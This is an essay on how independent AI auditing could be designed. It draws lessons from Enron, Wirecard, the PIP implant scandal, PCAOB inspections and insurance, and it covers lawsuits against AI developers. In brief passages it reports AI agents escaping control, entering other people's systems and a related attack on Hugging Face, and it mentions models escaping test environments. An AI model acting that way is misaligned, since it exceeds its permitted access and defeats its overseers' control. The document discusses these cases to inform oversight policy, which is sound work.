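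Two teams working separately can also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably finds about half of all faults, which suggests a total of

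(12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. This estimate will often be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones. But if two good teams find almost entirely different faults, there are probably many more to find.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging developers to give several evaluation groups the same access their own safety staff have. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the work. Both changes would make it easier to compare teams, though a second team is expensive when so few people can do evaluations.

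### Cooperation with an assigned auditor

A pollution auditor needs little from a plant beyond access to its chimney and drains. An AI evaluator may need the developer's engineers to set up the model, explain the training records and fix broken tools. A developer that resents an assigned evaluator could obey every rule and still answer slowly, send junior staff and volunteer no information.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum that a legal requirement demands, which can make it harder for assessors to get the support they need for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, argues in the same article that strong legal requirements can prevent testing that is only for show.

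Both may be right, since a law can require some kinds of cooperation much more easily than others. India's new rules let government-assigned auditors enter a site, take samples and obtain the documents they need. A similar rule for AI could list the model versions, test results and records a developer must provide, and set a deadline for each. The evaluator could report every refusal or long delay, and the public body could treat missing evidence as a failed check. These measures would deal with most deliberate obstruction, but they can't make an engineer mention a worry nobody has asked about.

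The developer could therefore keep inviting evaluators to help find and repair faults, while an assigned auditor writes the report that customers and governments rely on. The invited evaluators could still work closely with the engineers, and the auditor would have the right to read their findings. But the engineers might become more guarded with the evaluators if they knew an auditor would read everything the evaluators wrote down.

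## How accounting and medical devices changed after auditors missed fraud

Gujarat took the choice of auditor away from the plants. After their own scandals, the United States (for company accounts) and the European Union (for medical devices) made less drastic changes. They still let companies choose and pay their auditors, but changed the rules around the payment. Most proposals for AI auditing would do the same, so these two systems are a closer guide to them than Gujarat's.

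### How Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's books

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company in Texas. Enron hid debts and bad investments by moving them into partnerships that it left out of its accounts. The rules at the time let a company leave out a partnership if an outsider controlled it and had put up at least 3% of its money. Some of Enron's partnerships didn't meet even that test. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran others and made a fortune from their deals with Enron.

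Andersen knew about some of this. In February 2001, its accountants discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and his income from one partnership, according to Fox News (2015). They decided to keep Enron as a client because they judged that Andersen could manage the risks, and they thought Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year. Andersen took Carl Bass, one of its accounting specialists, off Enron work after he objected to some of Enron's methods and Enron complained about him.

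Enron paid Andersen about $25 million a year for the audit and, as the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported, another $27 million for consulting. The consulting gave Andersen more to lose by saying no, because an angry client could cancel both contracts. The client could also punish its auditor by buying less consulting, without having to explain a change of auditors to shareholders. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the newspaper that nobody yet knew enough to say whether the fees influenced Andersen's judgment. The records of the February meeting show that the people weighing the risk had the fees in mind, but don't prove that the fees influenced their judgment.

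In October 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. Federal investigators began asking questions, and staff at the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, destroyed Enron documents. Enron went bankrupt in December. Its 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, and 28,000 people at Andersen also lost their jobs. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm gave up its licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then other firms had bought most of the business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

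No fee from Enron was worth losing the whole firm, so concern for its reputation should have made Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, strict. It wasn't, probably because the partners on the Enron account gained directly from keeping the client, while everyone at the firm shared the risk. An AI evaluator with an excellent reputation could make the same mistake if it rewarded its staff for keeping developers happy.

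### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In July 2002, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Audit firms must register with the PCAOB before they can audit a listed company. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, review the evidence behind them and assess the firm's quality controls. The board can demand documents and testimony, and it can punish firms. Only two of its five members may be or have been certified accountants. Most of its money comes from a fee charged to listed companies in proportion to their market value, so an audit firm can't cut off its funding after a bad report.

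The PCAOB publishes its findings with one large exception: it never publishes its criticism of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the faults within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but investors can't find out in the meantime which firms had weak controls.

The Act also bars an auditor from selling certain services to a company while auditing it, including bookkeeping, financial computer systems, valuations, management, and legal advice. An auditor may still do tax work if the client's directors approve. A comparable rule for AI would probably stop Accenture from evaluating Anthropic while the two run a joint business, and stop Goodfire from auditing OpenAI while it helps OpenAI repair its models.

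The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must leave the client after five years. The limit used to be seven, according to EY (2017). A new partner has less reason to defend old judgments, but still works for a firm that wants to keep the client and can stay for decades. Congress ordered a study of rotating whole firms but did not require firms to rotate.

A committee of independent directors, rather than managers, now chooses the auditor, sets its pay and settles its disputes with management. Committee members may take no other fees from the company. This arrangement works fairly well for accounts because directors answer to shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false. It would work less well for AI because shareholders may lose very little when a developer's model helps a criminal rob strangers, which gives directors less reason to want a strict auditor. AI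 developers could more easily copy the committee's other duty, which is to let employees report accounting concerns anonymously. An engineer who was afraid to tell an evaluator that a monitoring system had been turned off could then report it anonymously to the directors.

Finally, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains nothing materially false, that they have evaluated the company's internal controls within the past 90 days, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. If misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, they must repay a year's bonuses. The head of an AI developer could sign a similar statement that evaluators had received every serious incident report. Signing it would cost almost nothing and would make it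 harder for an executive to claim that someone else was responsible for an omission.

### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB's main measure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The table gives this rate for all inspected firms, the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), and Ernst & Young (EY) alone. The figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*, Brasseur (2024) and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

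| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four | EY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% | — | 21% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% | 46% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | — | 8% | 5% |

A deficient audit can still reach the right answer, as when an auditor never confirms a bank balance but the money is there. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. The Center represents the audit industry, and its figure is a little too reassuring because companies correct only the errors that somebody finds. However, inspectors mostly choose risky audits, so the rates in the table are probably higher than the rate for all audits.

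George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that the Big Four improved as much in 2025 as their inspection results suggest. Writing for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a deficiency rate of 14% to 17%. At EY, inspectors found deficiencies in 18 of 64 audits in 2024 and three of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Chance differences in which audits were inspected would almost never produce a drop that large.

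The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer suspects that audit firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings from the draft reports, but he admits that this is speculation, since the process is secret. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34% and 33%, so inspectors probably didn't become lenient with everyone. The difference could reflect real improvement at the Big Four or favours for the most powerful firms.

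The levy protects the PCAOB from pressure by the firms it inspects, but the SEC approves its budget and can remove its members. A similar board for AI auditors would be just as exposed to pressure from a government that wanted its country's developers to look safe. The board could at least publish each finding it cut from a draft and explain why.

Deficiency rates don't show whether inspections improve audits, because a lower rate may come from better auditors or more lenient inspectors. It is more useful to compare auditors who can be inspected with those who can't. For years, some countries barred PCAOB inspectors from audit firms that worked for companies listed in America. Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). The firms open to inspection warned more often that a client might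 fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries differ in other ways too, so this evidence is less convincing than a randomised experiment. But it is consistent with the result from Gujarat, where auditors became more honest when somebody might recheck their work.

### Wirecard and the missing bank balance

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The money was supposedly in bank accounts in Asia under a trustee's control. EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade, and for several years it reportedly accepted documents from the trustee and Wirecard without confirming directly with the bank.

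Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply to Wirecard, which was not listed in America, but Germany already had a public body to oversee auditors, and European rules limited the consulting they could sell and how long a firm could keep a client. Such rules make it easier for an auditor to object to problems it finds, but they do less to make it look for them. An auditor would have needed no special independence to ask the bank. In 2023, long after investors had lost their money, the German oversight body fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

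An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with an AI developer. If they ask for the record of a training run, they may receive a file that the developer has exported and edited. It would be safer to take the record directly from the system that produced it and compare it with something the safety team doesn't control, such as the bill for computing power.

Outsiders noticed Wirecard's problems first. The *Financial Times* questioned its accounts for years, and in 2019 the German financial regulator responded by banning bets against its shares and filing a criminal complaint against the reporters. A clean audit opinion makes it easier to dismiss critics, so AI auditors should have a duty to investigate credible complaints from outside researchers and report what they find.

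### How PIP's breast implants kept their certificate

In Europe, the manufacturer of a riskier medical device hires a "notified body" to check it before sale, rather than applying to a single agency for approval. Notified bodies are usually private companies that national governments have designated for this work. The notified body reviews the design documents and the manufacturer's quality control system. If it is satisfied, the manufacturer can sell the device throughout the European Union.

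The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify them. The approved design used medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French authorities discovered this in 2010. By then more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP's implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

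TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff used the warning to hide the industrial silicone and the records that mentioned it, so TÜV saw a tidy factory and documents that described the approved product. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Her argument is persuasive, because a company that sells thousands of implants must buy a great deal of silicone, and an auditor could have checked which kind PIP was buying.

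### What courts decided about the certifier

PIP was insolvent, so patients sued TÜV. Schmitt asked for €40,000. German courts rejected her claim twice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what European law required of a notified body.

In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies, which certify medical devices, to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once a notified body has evidence that a device may break the rules, it must do everything necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that certification exists to protect the people who use the devices, but it left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

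Schmitt lost when her case returned to Germany. French courts disagreed with one another for years. In 2013, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court sided with TÜV in 2015, France's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. A patient's chance of compensation therefore depended heavily on where she sued and how long she could wait.

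The duty set by the European ruling is sensible for an honest certifier, but it may encourage a careless one not to look, because a notified body that never opens the invoices is less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to act. A rule for AI auditors could avoid this by listing a few steps that every audit must include and making the auditor liable for skipping them or for ignoring a warning. An auditor who took the steps and still missed a well-hidden fault would not be liable. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar, a safe harbour for auditors who follow established best practices.

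Liability works only if the auditor has something to lose. Suppose, with invented figures in millions of dollars, that failing a client would cost an auditor 5 in future fees. If it passes the client wrongly, there is a 10% chance that a court will later order it to pay 100. The expected cost of passing the client is then

0.10 × 100 = 10

and the auditor does better to be honest. But a small non-profit with assets of 3 can lose no more than 3, so its expected cost is

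0.10 × 3 = 0.3

and the threat of a lawsuit hardly matters beside the 5 in fees. Lawsuits against small AI evaluators would therefore deter little carelessness unless the evaluators carried insurance. Too much liability would do harm as well, since capable groups might refuse to evaluate the most dangerous models.

### Stricter rules, fewer certifiers and longer queues

Mezher (2017) notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP case heavily influenced the revision of Europe's device law. The new regulation, adopted in 2017, requires a notified body to make a surprise visit to each manufacturer of riskier devices at least once every five years and to test samples. PIP deceived its inspectors for most of a decade, so under this rule it would have faced one or two surprise visits. Even so few might have exposed the fraud, because PIP's method depended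 on having time to hide things.

The regulation also made it harder to become a notified body. Previously, each national government designated its own, and a manufacturer could hire one from any member state. If one government was lax, the weak certifiers it designated could approve products for sale across the EU. Now experts from the European Commission and other member states help assess each applicant. Every existing notified body also had to apply again.

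Europe had roughly 80 notified bodies for medical devices in the early 2010s, but only about 20 had qualified under the new rules when they took effect in May 2021. Existing products also needed new certificates, and a backlog formed. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications and the notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. At the average pace since May 2021, the remaining 6,100 would have taken more than four years, but most of the old certificates were due to expire within 19 months.

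Because hospitals might have run out of devices they had used safely for years, the EU in 2023 extended the deadline for new certificates to the end of 2027 for the riskiest products and the end of 2028 for others. Manufacturers had to meet certain conditions, including applying for a new certificate in time. The number of notified bodies has since risen to about 50. Raising standards for certifiers was reasonable after PIP, but it was a mistake to require every product to be recertified at the same time. As a result, old products stayed on the market for years longer under the rules that PIP had exploited.

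An AI law that required an audit before each release could cause the same problem much faster. For the developer in the first section, each week of delay costs $10 million, so eight weeks waiting for an auditor would add $80 million to the $37 million it already expects to bear. Every frontier developer would have the same complaint, and the government would face great pressure to postpone the rule. The government could start with a few developers or one kind of risk and widen the rule as more auditors qualify. Requiring periodic audits instead would also avoid the worst delays.

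### What AI auditors still lack

An accountant checks a company's books against accounting principles that every listed company must follow, and a notified body checks medical devices against legal requirements and technical standards. An AI auditor has much less to check against. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use the developer's own policies, applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. Using the developer's own policies can reward a company for promising little. A developer that promised to test once a year whether its model helps with biological weapons would pass if it ran that one test, while a developer that promised monthly tests and missed two would have broken its promise, despite testing ten times as often.

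Common criteria would make such results comparable, but developers could design models just to pass a fixed test. The 3% rule was clear, and Enron's accountants designed deals just to meet it. An auditor therefore needs permission to add its own tests and to give a bad report on a model that technically meets the standard.

AI auditing also lacks a body to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Until that exists, they suggest that AI companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists pay for published reviews of auditors' work. The first step could be for AI evaluators to keep their test code, transcripts and notes, as American accounting firms must keep their working papers for seven years. Without these records, future inspectors couldn't see how an evaluator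 reached its conclusions.

A regulator can remove an auditor only if other firms are able to replace it. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. If the PCAOB closed one of the four, many large companies would struggle to find another auditor that didn't already sell them consulting that an auditor isn't allowed to provide. The firms know this, so the threat of closure isn't very credible. AI has even fewer experienced evaluators, so an inspection body would need milder penalties that it could realistically impose, such as fines, compulsory retraining, or a ban on one kind of work.

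### When a certificate makes people less careful

A certificate can do harm if people trust it too much. Surgeons and patients had no practical way to test PIP's silicone, and the certificate gave them a reason not to worry. It covered PIP's design documents and quality system, but most patients could not have known that nobody at TÜV had tested the gel in their implants.

We can work out roughly when this effect outweighs the benefit of an audit. Suppose that 100 models in 1,000 have a serious fault, and that auditors catch 60 of the faulty models and keep them off the market. They pass the other 40 along with the 900 sound ones. The chance that a certified model is faulty is then

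40 ÷ 940 = 4.3%

compared with 10% before. But if customers now use certified models for more than

10 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 2.3

times as much risky work, such as medical advice, the faults will do more damage than they did without any audits. With a weak audit that catches only 10 of the 100 faulty models, the remaining risk is 90 ÷ 990, or 9.1%, and customers need to increase their risky use by only a tenth to cancel the benefit. (The extra use may be valuable in itself, which the calculation leaves out.)

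So the objection is a good argument against cheap, shallow certificates but not against thorough audits. It also depends on people being cautious when a model has no certificate. Many would believe the developer, since hundreds of millions of people already use models that no outsider has audited.

A certificate can help by stating which version of the model the auditor tested, what the auditor could see and what it did not examine. The certificate should also expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a finding lapse automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold, for example after the developer changes the model or the software around it. But busy customers may still read only the word "certified", so it matters more to them that the auditor can withdraw the certificate quickly and that the developer must then tell everyone who relied on it.

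## Insurers as the party that demands inspection

An insurer that wrongly passes a client has to pay for the resulting accident under its policy, whereas an audit firm that makes the same mistake keeps its fee and pays only if a court orders it to, perhaps years later. Supporters of AI insurance therefore hope that insurers would make developers accept serious inspections, without a government having to design the inspections or choose the inspectors.

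### How selling cover leads to inspection

Suppose that a factory owner must compensate anyone hurt when a boiler explodes. One explosion could ruin the owner, who therefore pays an insurer a yearly premium to bear the cost. The insurer now needs to know how likely the boiler is to explode. With invented figures, say that an explosion costs $100,000, and that the yearly chance is 1% for a neglected boiler and 0.2% for a sound one. The expected claims are

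0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 for the neglected boiler

0.002 × $100,000 = $200 for the sound one

An insurer that can't tell sound boilers from neglected ones, and covers equal numbers of each, must charge about $600 a year per boiler. A rival that sends an inspector can offer the owners of sound boilers $300 and win all their business. The first insurer keeps the neglected boilers and loses $400 a year on each. Soon every insurer inspects, and an owner who repairs a neglected boiler saves several hundred dollars a year. Careless inspection is also expensive, because each neglected boiler passed as sound costs the insurer an extra $800 a year on average.

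Insurance also gives the owner less reason to be careful, because someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how insurers fight it. They leave part of the loss with the customer, match the premium to the risk, monitor the customer, and refuse cover to anyone who ignores safety standards. Insurance reduces accidents only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though his article also discusses many cases where insurers failed.)

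An insurer may even gain more from safety than its customers do. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. Its owner earns nothing from that, but an insurer that covers the whole street does, according to a blog post from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). In 1752, Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, in Philadelphia. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, says the mutual encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment.

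### Steam boilers and electrical goods

Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century. In 1865, an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,000 people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut the following year and sold inspection and insurance together. The customer paid for the inspection, as in any auditee-pays arrangement, but the company also had to pay if a boiler it had inspected and insured exploded.

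Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894, when fire insurers, worried about the new electric wiring, paid an engineer named William Merrill to test electrical products. One insurer would have gained little by testing every lamp and switch itself, since its rivals could have used the results for free. Manufacturers later paid for the tests, which gave the laboratory a conflict of interest. But fire insurers lost money when a bad product passed, so they had a reason to monitor the laboratory.

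Boiler explosions became much rarer during the twentieth century, but it is hard to say how much credit insurers deserve, because manufacturers also began using better steel, engineers agreed on a standard design code, and states passed inspection laws. Massachusetts passed its law after a 1905 explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people, almost 40 years after the Hartford company began inspecting boilers.

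### Nuclear power

Insurers would not cover the first American nuclear plants. They had no record of accidents to work from, and a single bad one could have bankrupted them. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what the industry must pay for an accident. Each site now carries about $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes to a second layer, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides who pays for any damage above that amount.

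American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides the private layer of nuclear liability insurance. Its nuclear engineers regularly inspect plants, and the results affect each plant's premium. The pool can lose only about $500 million on an accident, whether the damage comes to $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little financial reason to care about the difference.

The pool already insured the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania when one of the plant's reactors partly melted down in 1979. The pool's inspections did not prevent that accident, though Trout thinks the pool makes a real effort to monitor plants, and nobody can tell how many accidents would have happened without that monitoring.

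After Three Mile Island, plant owners realised that one careless operator could turn the public against them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and collects good practices. They also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but according to Trout it once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. The leak worked because the regulator could take away the plant's licence.

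Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry policing itself, and no American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. Federal regulation also became stricter after that accident, so the insurers weren't solely responsible for the improvement.

AI developers would find this system hard to copy. NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, so members who support strict inspections are protecting their own property, which is worth billions. An AI model that attacks someone else's network may cause no damage to its developer's property. Most of the utilities that founded INPO were also local monopolies that risked little by sharing what they knew, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

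A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

### Whether insured companies have fewer accidents

The studies that Trout reviews suggest that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes makes companies less careful and at best helps a little. Insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to reduce harm. This makes sense, because an insurer that could lose a large sum on one customer will send an engineer to inspect it, but can't afford to do that for thousands of small customers. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

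Drivers who let an insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30% safer, according to another study he cites. But they were safer than average to begin with, and reckless drivers might not react the same way.

A liability insurer can also save money by making it harder for victims to win in court, which doesn't prevent any harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who conceal damaging findings, and insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly coached those employers on how to avoid being sued. Trout thinks strict liability would help, because a company that must pay whether or not it was careless gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

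Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent for AI, and it is not encouraging. Insurers learned to charge for cyber risk but did much less to reduce it. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security.

### Lawsuits against AI developers

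Developers have little reason to buy liability insurance unless they expect to pay for harm. Under current American law, they are liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that the precaution would have prevented the harm, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. Because AI has few well-established precautions, many victims would probably lose in court.

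Governments are now testing in court what AI developers can be held liable for. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

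California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is about how the company develops and tests its models. The state calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It claims OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also claims unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

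OpenAI says California's suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. No court has ruled on California's claims.

The state wants court orders, the return of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe about $200,000 if the court counted the 80 or so times that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million people who read a misleading statement.

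However, liability policies often exclude penalties and the return of profits, so California's suit may create less demand for insurance than the headlines suggest. A claim for damages, like Florida's, would create more if it succeeded.

Lawsuits can also make audits riskier for a developer. Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). An audit report that a company had ignored would also be strong evidence for a plaintiff. A developer that doesn't expect to fix its faults therefore has one more reason not to look for them.

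### What insurers sell to AI companies, and what they exclude

According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that it falls under ordinary policies that never mention AI. An insurer that has not priced the risk separately has little reason to inspect the model.

Insurers are starting to remove AI coverage from these policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude injury, property damage and claims such as defamation when they arise from generative AI, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts similar exclusions in the policies that protect company directors and professionals.

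By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the option to use it, so the number of filings doesn't measure how many customers have lost cover. Marsh, the largest broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions.

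These exclusions are a problem for the theory that insurers will inspect what they don't understand, because insurers can also refuse to cover it, which costs them less than an inspection.

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Its HSB division, which grew out of the Hartford boiler company, sells a policy for small businesses. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, the policy would cover, for example, water damage after a customer followed a chatbot's faulty instructions for installing an appliance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market, combines insurance with a standard for AI agents.

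Insurers often price these policies by running simulations to estimate a model's error rate, so the customer has in effect bought an audit. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that insurers also ask for evaluation results, model cards and records of bias tests. The company's answers can become part of the contract, and the insurer may then refuse a claim if an answer was false. This gives the company a good reason not to exaggerate its test results.

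The threat of losing cover can also backfire. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes use a safety problem reported internally to deny executives cover. Executives who feared this might prefer that their staff not put problems in writing.

According to Bloomberg Law, some AI insurance policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read literally, that exclusion would apply to almost every large pretrained model.

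### When a lower premium pays for an audit

The hypothetical developer from the first section would lose $22 million by commissioning an audit, so it would buy one if its insurer lowered the premium by more than that. The audit would reduce the expected harm to strangers by $100 million. If the developer were liable for all of this harm and its policy covered it, the premium could fall by nearly $100 million. If courts made the developer pay for only a fifth of the harm, the premium could fall by at most $20 million, so the developer would still refuse the audit.

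A developer that was fully liable, able to pay and realistic about the risk would count the harm from an accident as its own cost and commission an audit without an insurer. Insurance adds an incentive when a company could not pay for a disaster, underestimates the chance of one, or has managers who expect to have left by then. A premium makes such a company pay for the risk every year. Trout finds that the largest AI developers could probably pay for most accidents, and worries more about overconfident founders and competition for customers.

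Now suppose that the developer ignores rare disasters and looks only at its premium. The expected harm of 100 comes from a 1% chance of an accident costing 10,000, or $10 billion, which the audit would prevent. If the policy pays at most 50, like Munich Re's, the insurer saves only

0.01 × 50 = 0.5

and would not even pay the auditor's fee of 2. To lower the premium by 22, the insurer would have to cover at least

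22 ÷ 0.01 = 2,200

or $2.2 billion. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times carried, that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. At today's limits, then, insurers have a reason to check for common mistakes but very little reason to pay for months of searching for a rare catastrophe.

### Mandatory insurance in place of hired verifiers

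A developer that underestimates its risks will also see little need for insurance, so some proposals would make it compulsory. The Institute for Law and AI argued for this in 2026, in the AI Frontiers article that criticised letting developers choose and pay independent verification organizations. Developers would instead have to carry liability insurance, and the insurers assessing their safety would have their own capital at stake.

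A developer could presumably still shop around for an insurer, but insurers have more reason than verifiers not to compete by being lenient. An insurer expects to lose money on a customer it undercharges, while a verifier that lowers its standards gains a customer and loses almost nothing immediately. This protection is weaker when accidents are rare, because an underwriter may sell underpriced policies for years and leave the claims to a successor.

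LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that liability also adjusts automatically to the size of the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who often know which ones are cheapest and most effective. A law that required one particular test would need rewriting whenever the technology changed.

Trout warns that a broad insurance mandate with low coverage limits would be worse than a narrow one aimed at catastrophes. He proposes that one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, cover a few major developers. He would also ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer that used one would be inspecting itself.

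A sole insurer could be strict without losing customers to a rival, and it would keep the full benefit of any safety research it paid for. But no competitor would correct it if it misjudged a risk. If the developers owned the insurer, they would also be judging one another's safety, and might agree to apply lenient standards to everyone.

### Disasters that insurers cannot afford

Insurers do best when accidents are frequent enough to estimate their rate and don't all happen at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will get fewer than 20 in at least 199 years out of 200. If instead every customer uses the same model and one fault causes all the accidents, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims at once, costing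 $10 billion. The average yearly cost is still $100 million, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much in reserve.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon says insurers could bear a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion, while insurers that specialise in AI think the biggest developers' potential liabilities already reach tens or even hundreds of billions.

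Without past claims to count, an insurer has to work out how an accident might happen. Insurers have done this fairly well for nuclear plants, where they knew what to worry about. They did badly with terrorism before September 2001 and with the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic, though Trout notes that governments and markets didn't foresee these either. Outside evaluators could help even if no insurer hired them. Once they have shown that a model can escape its test environment, for example, an insurer can start to price that risk.

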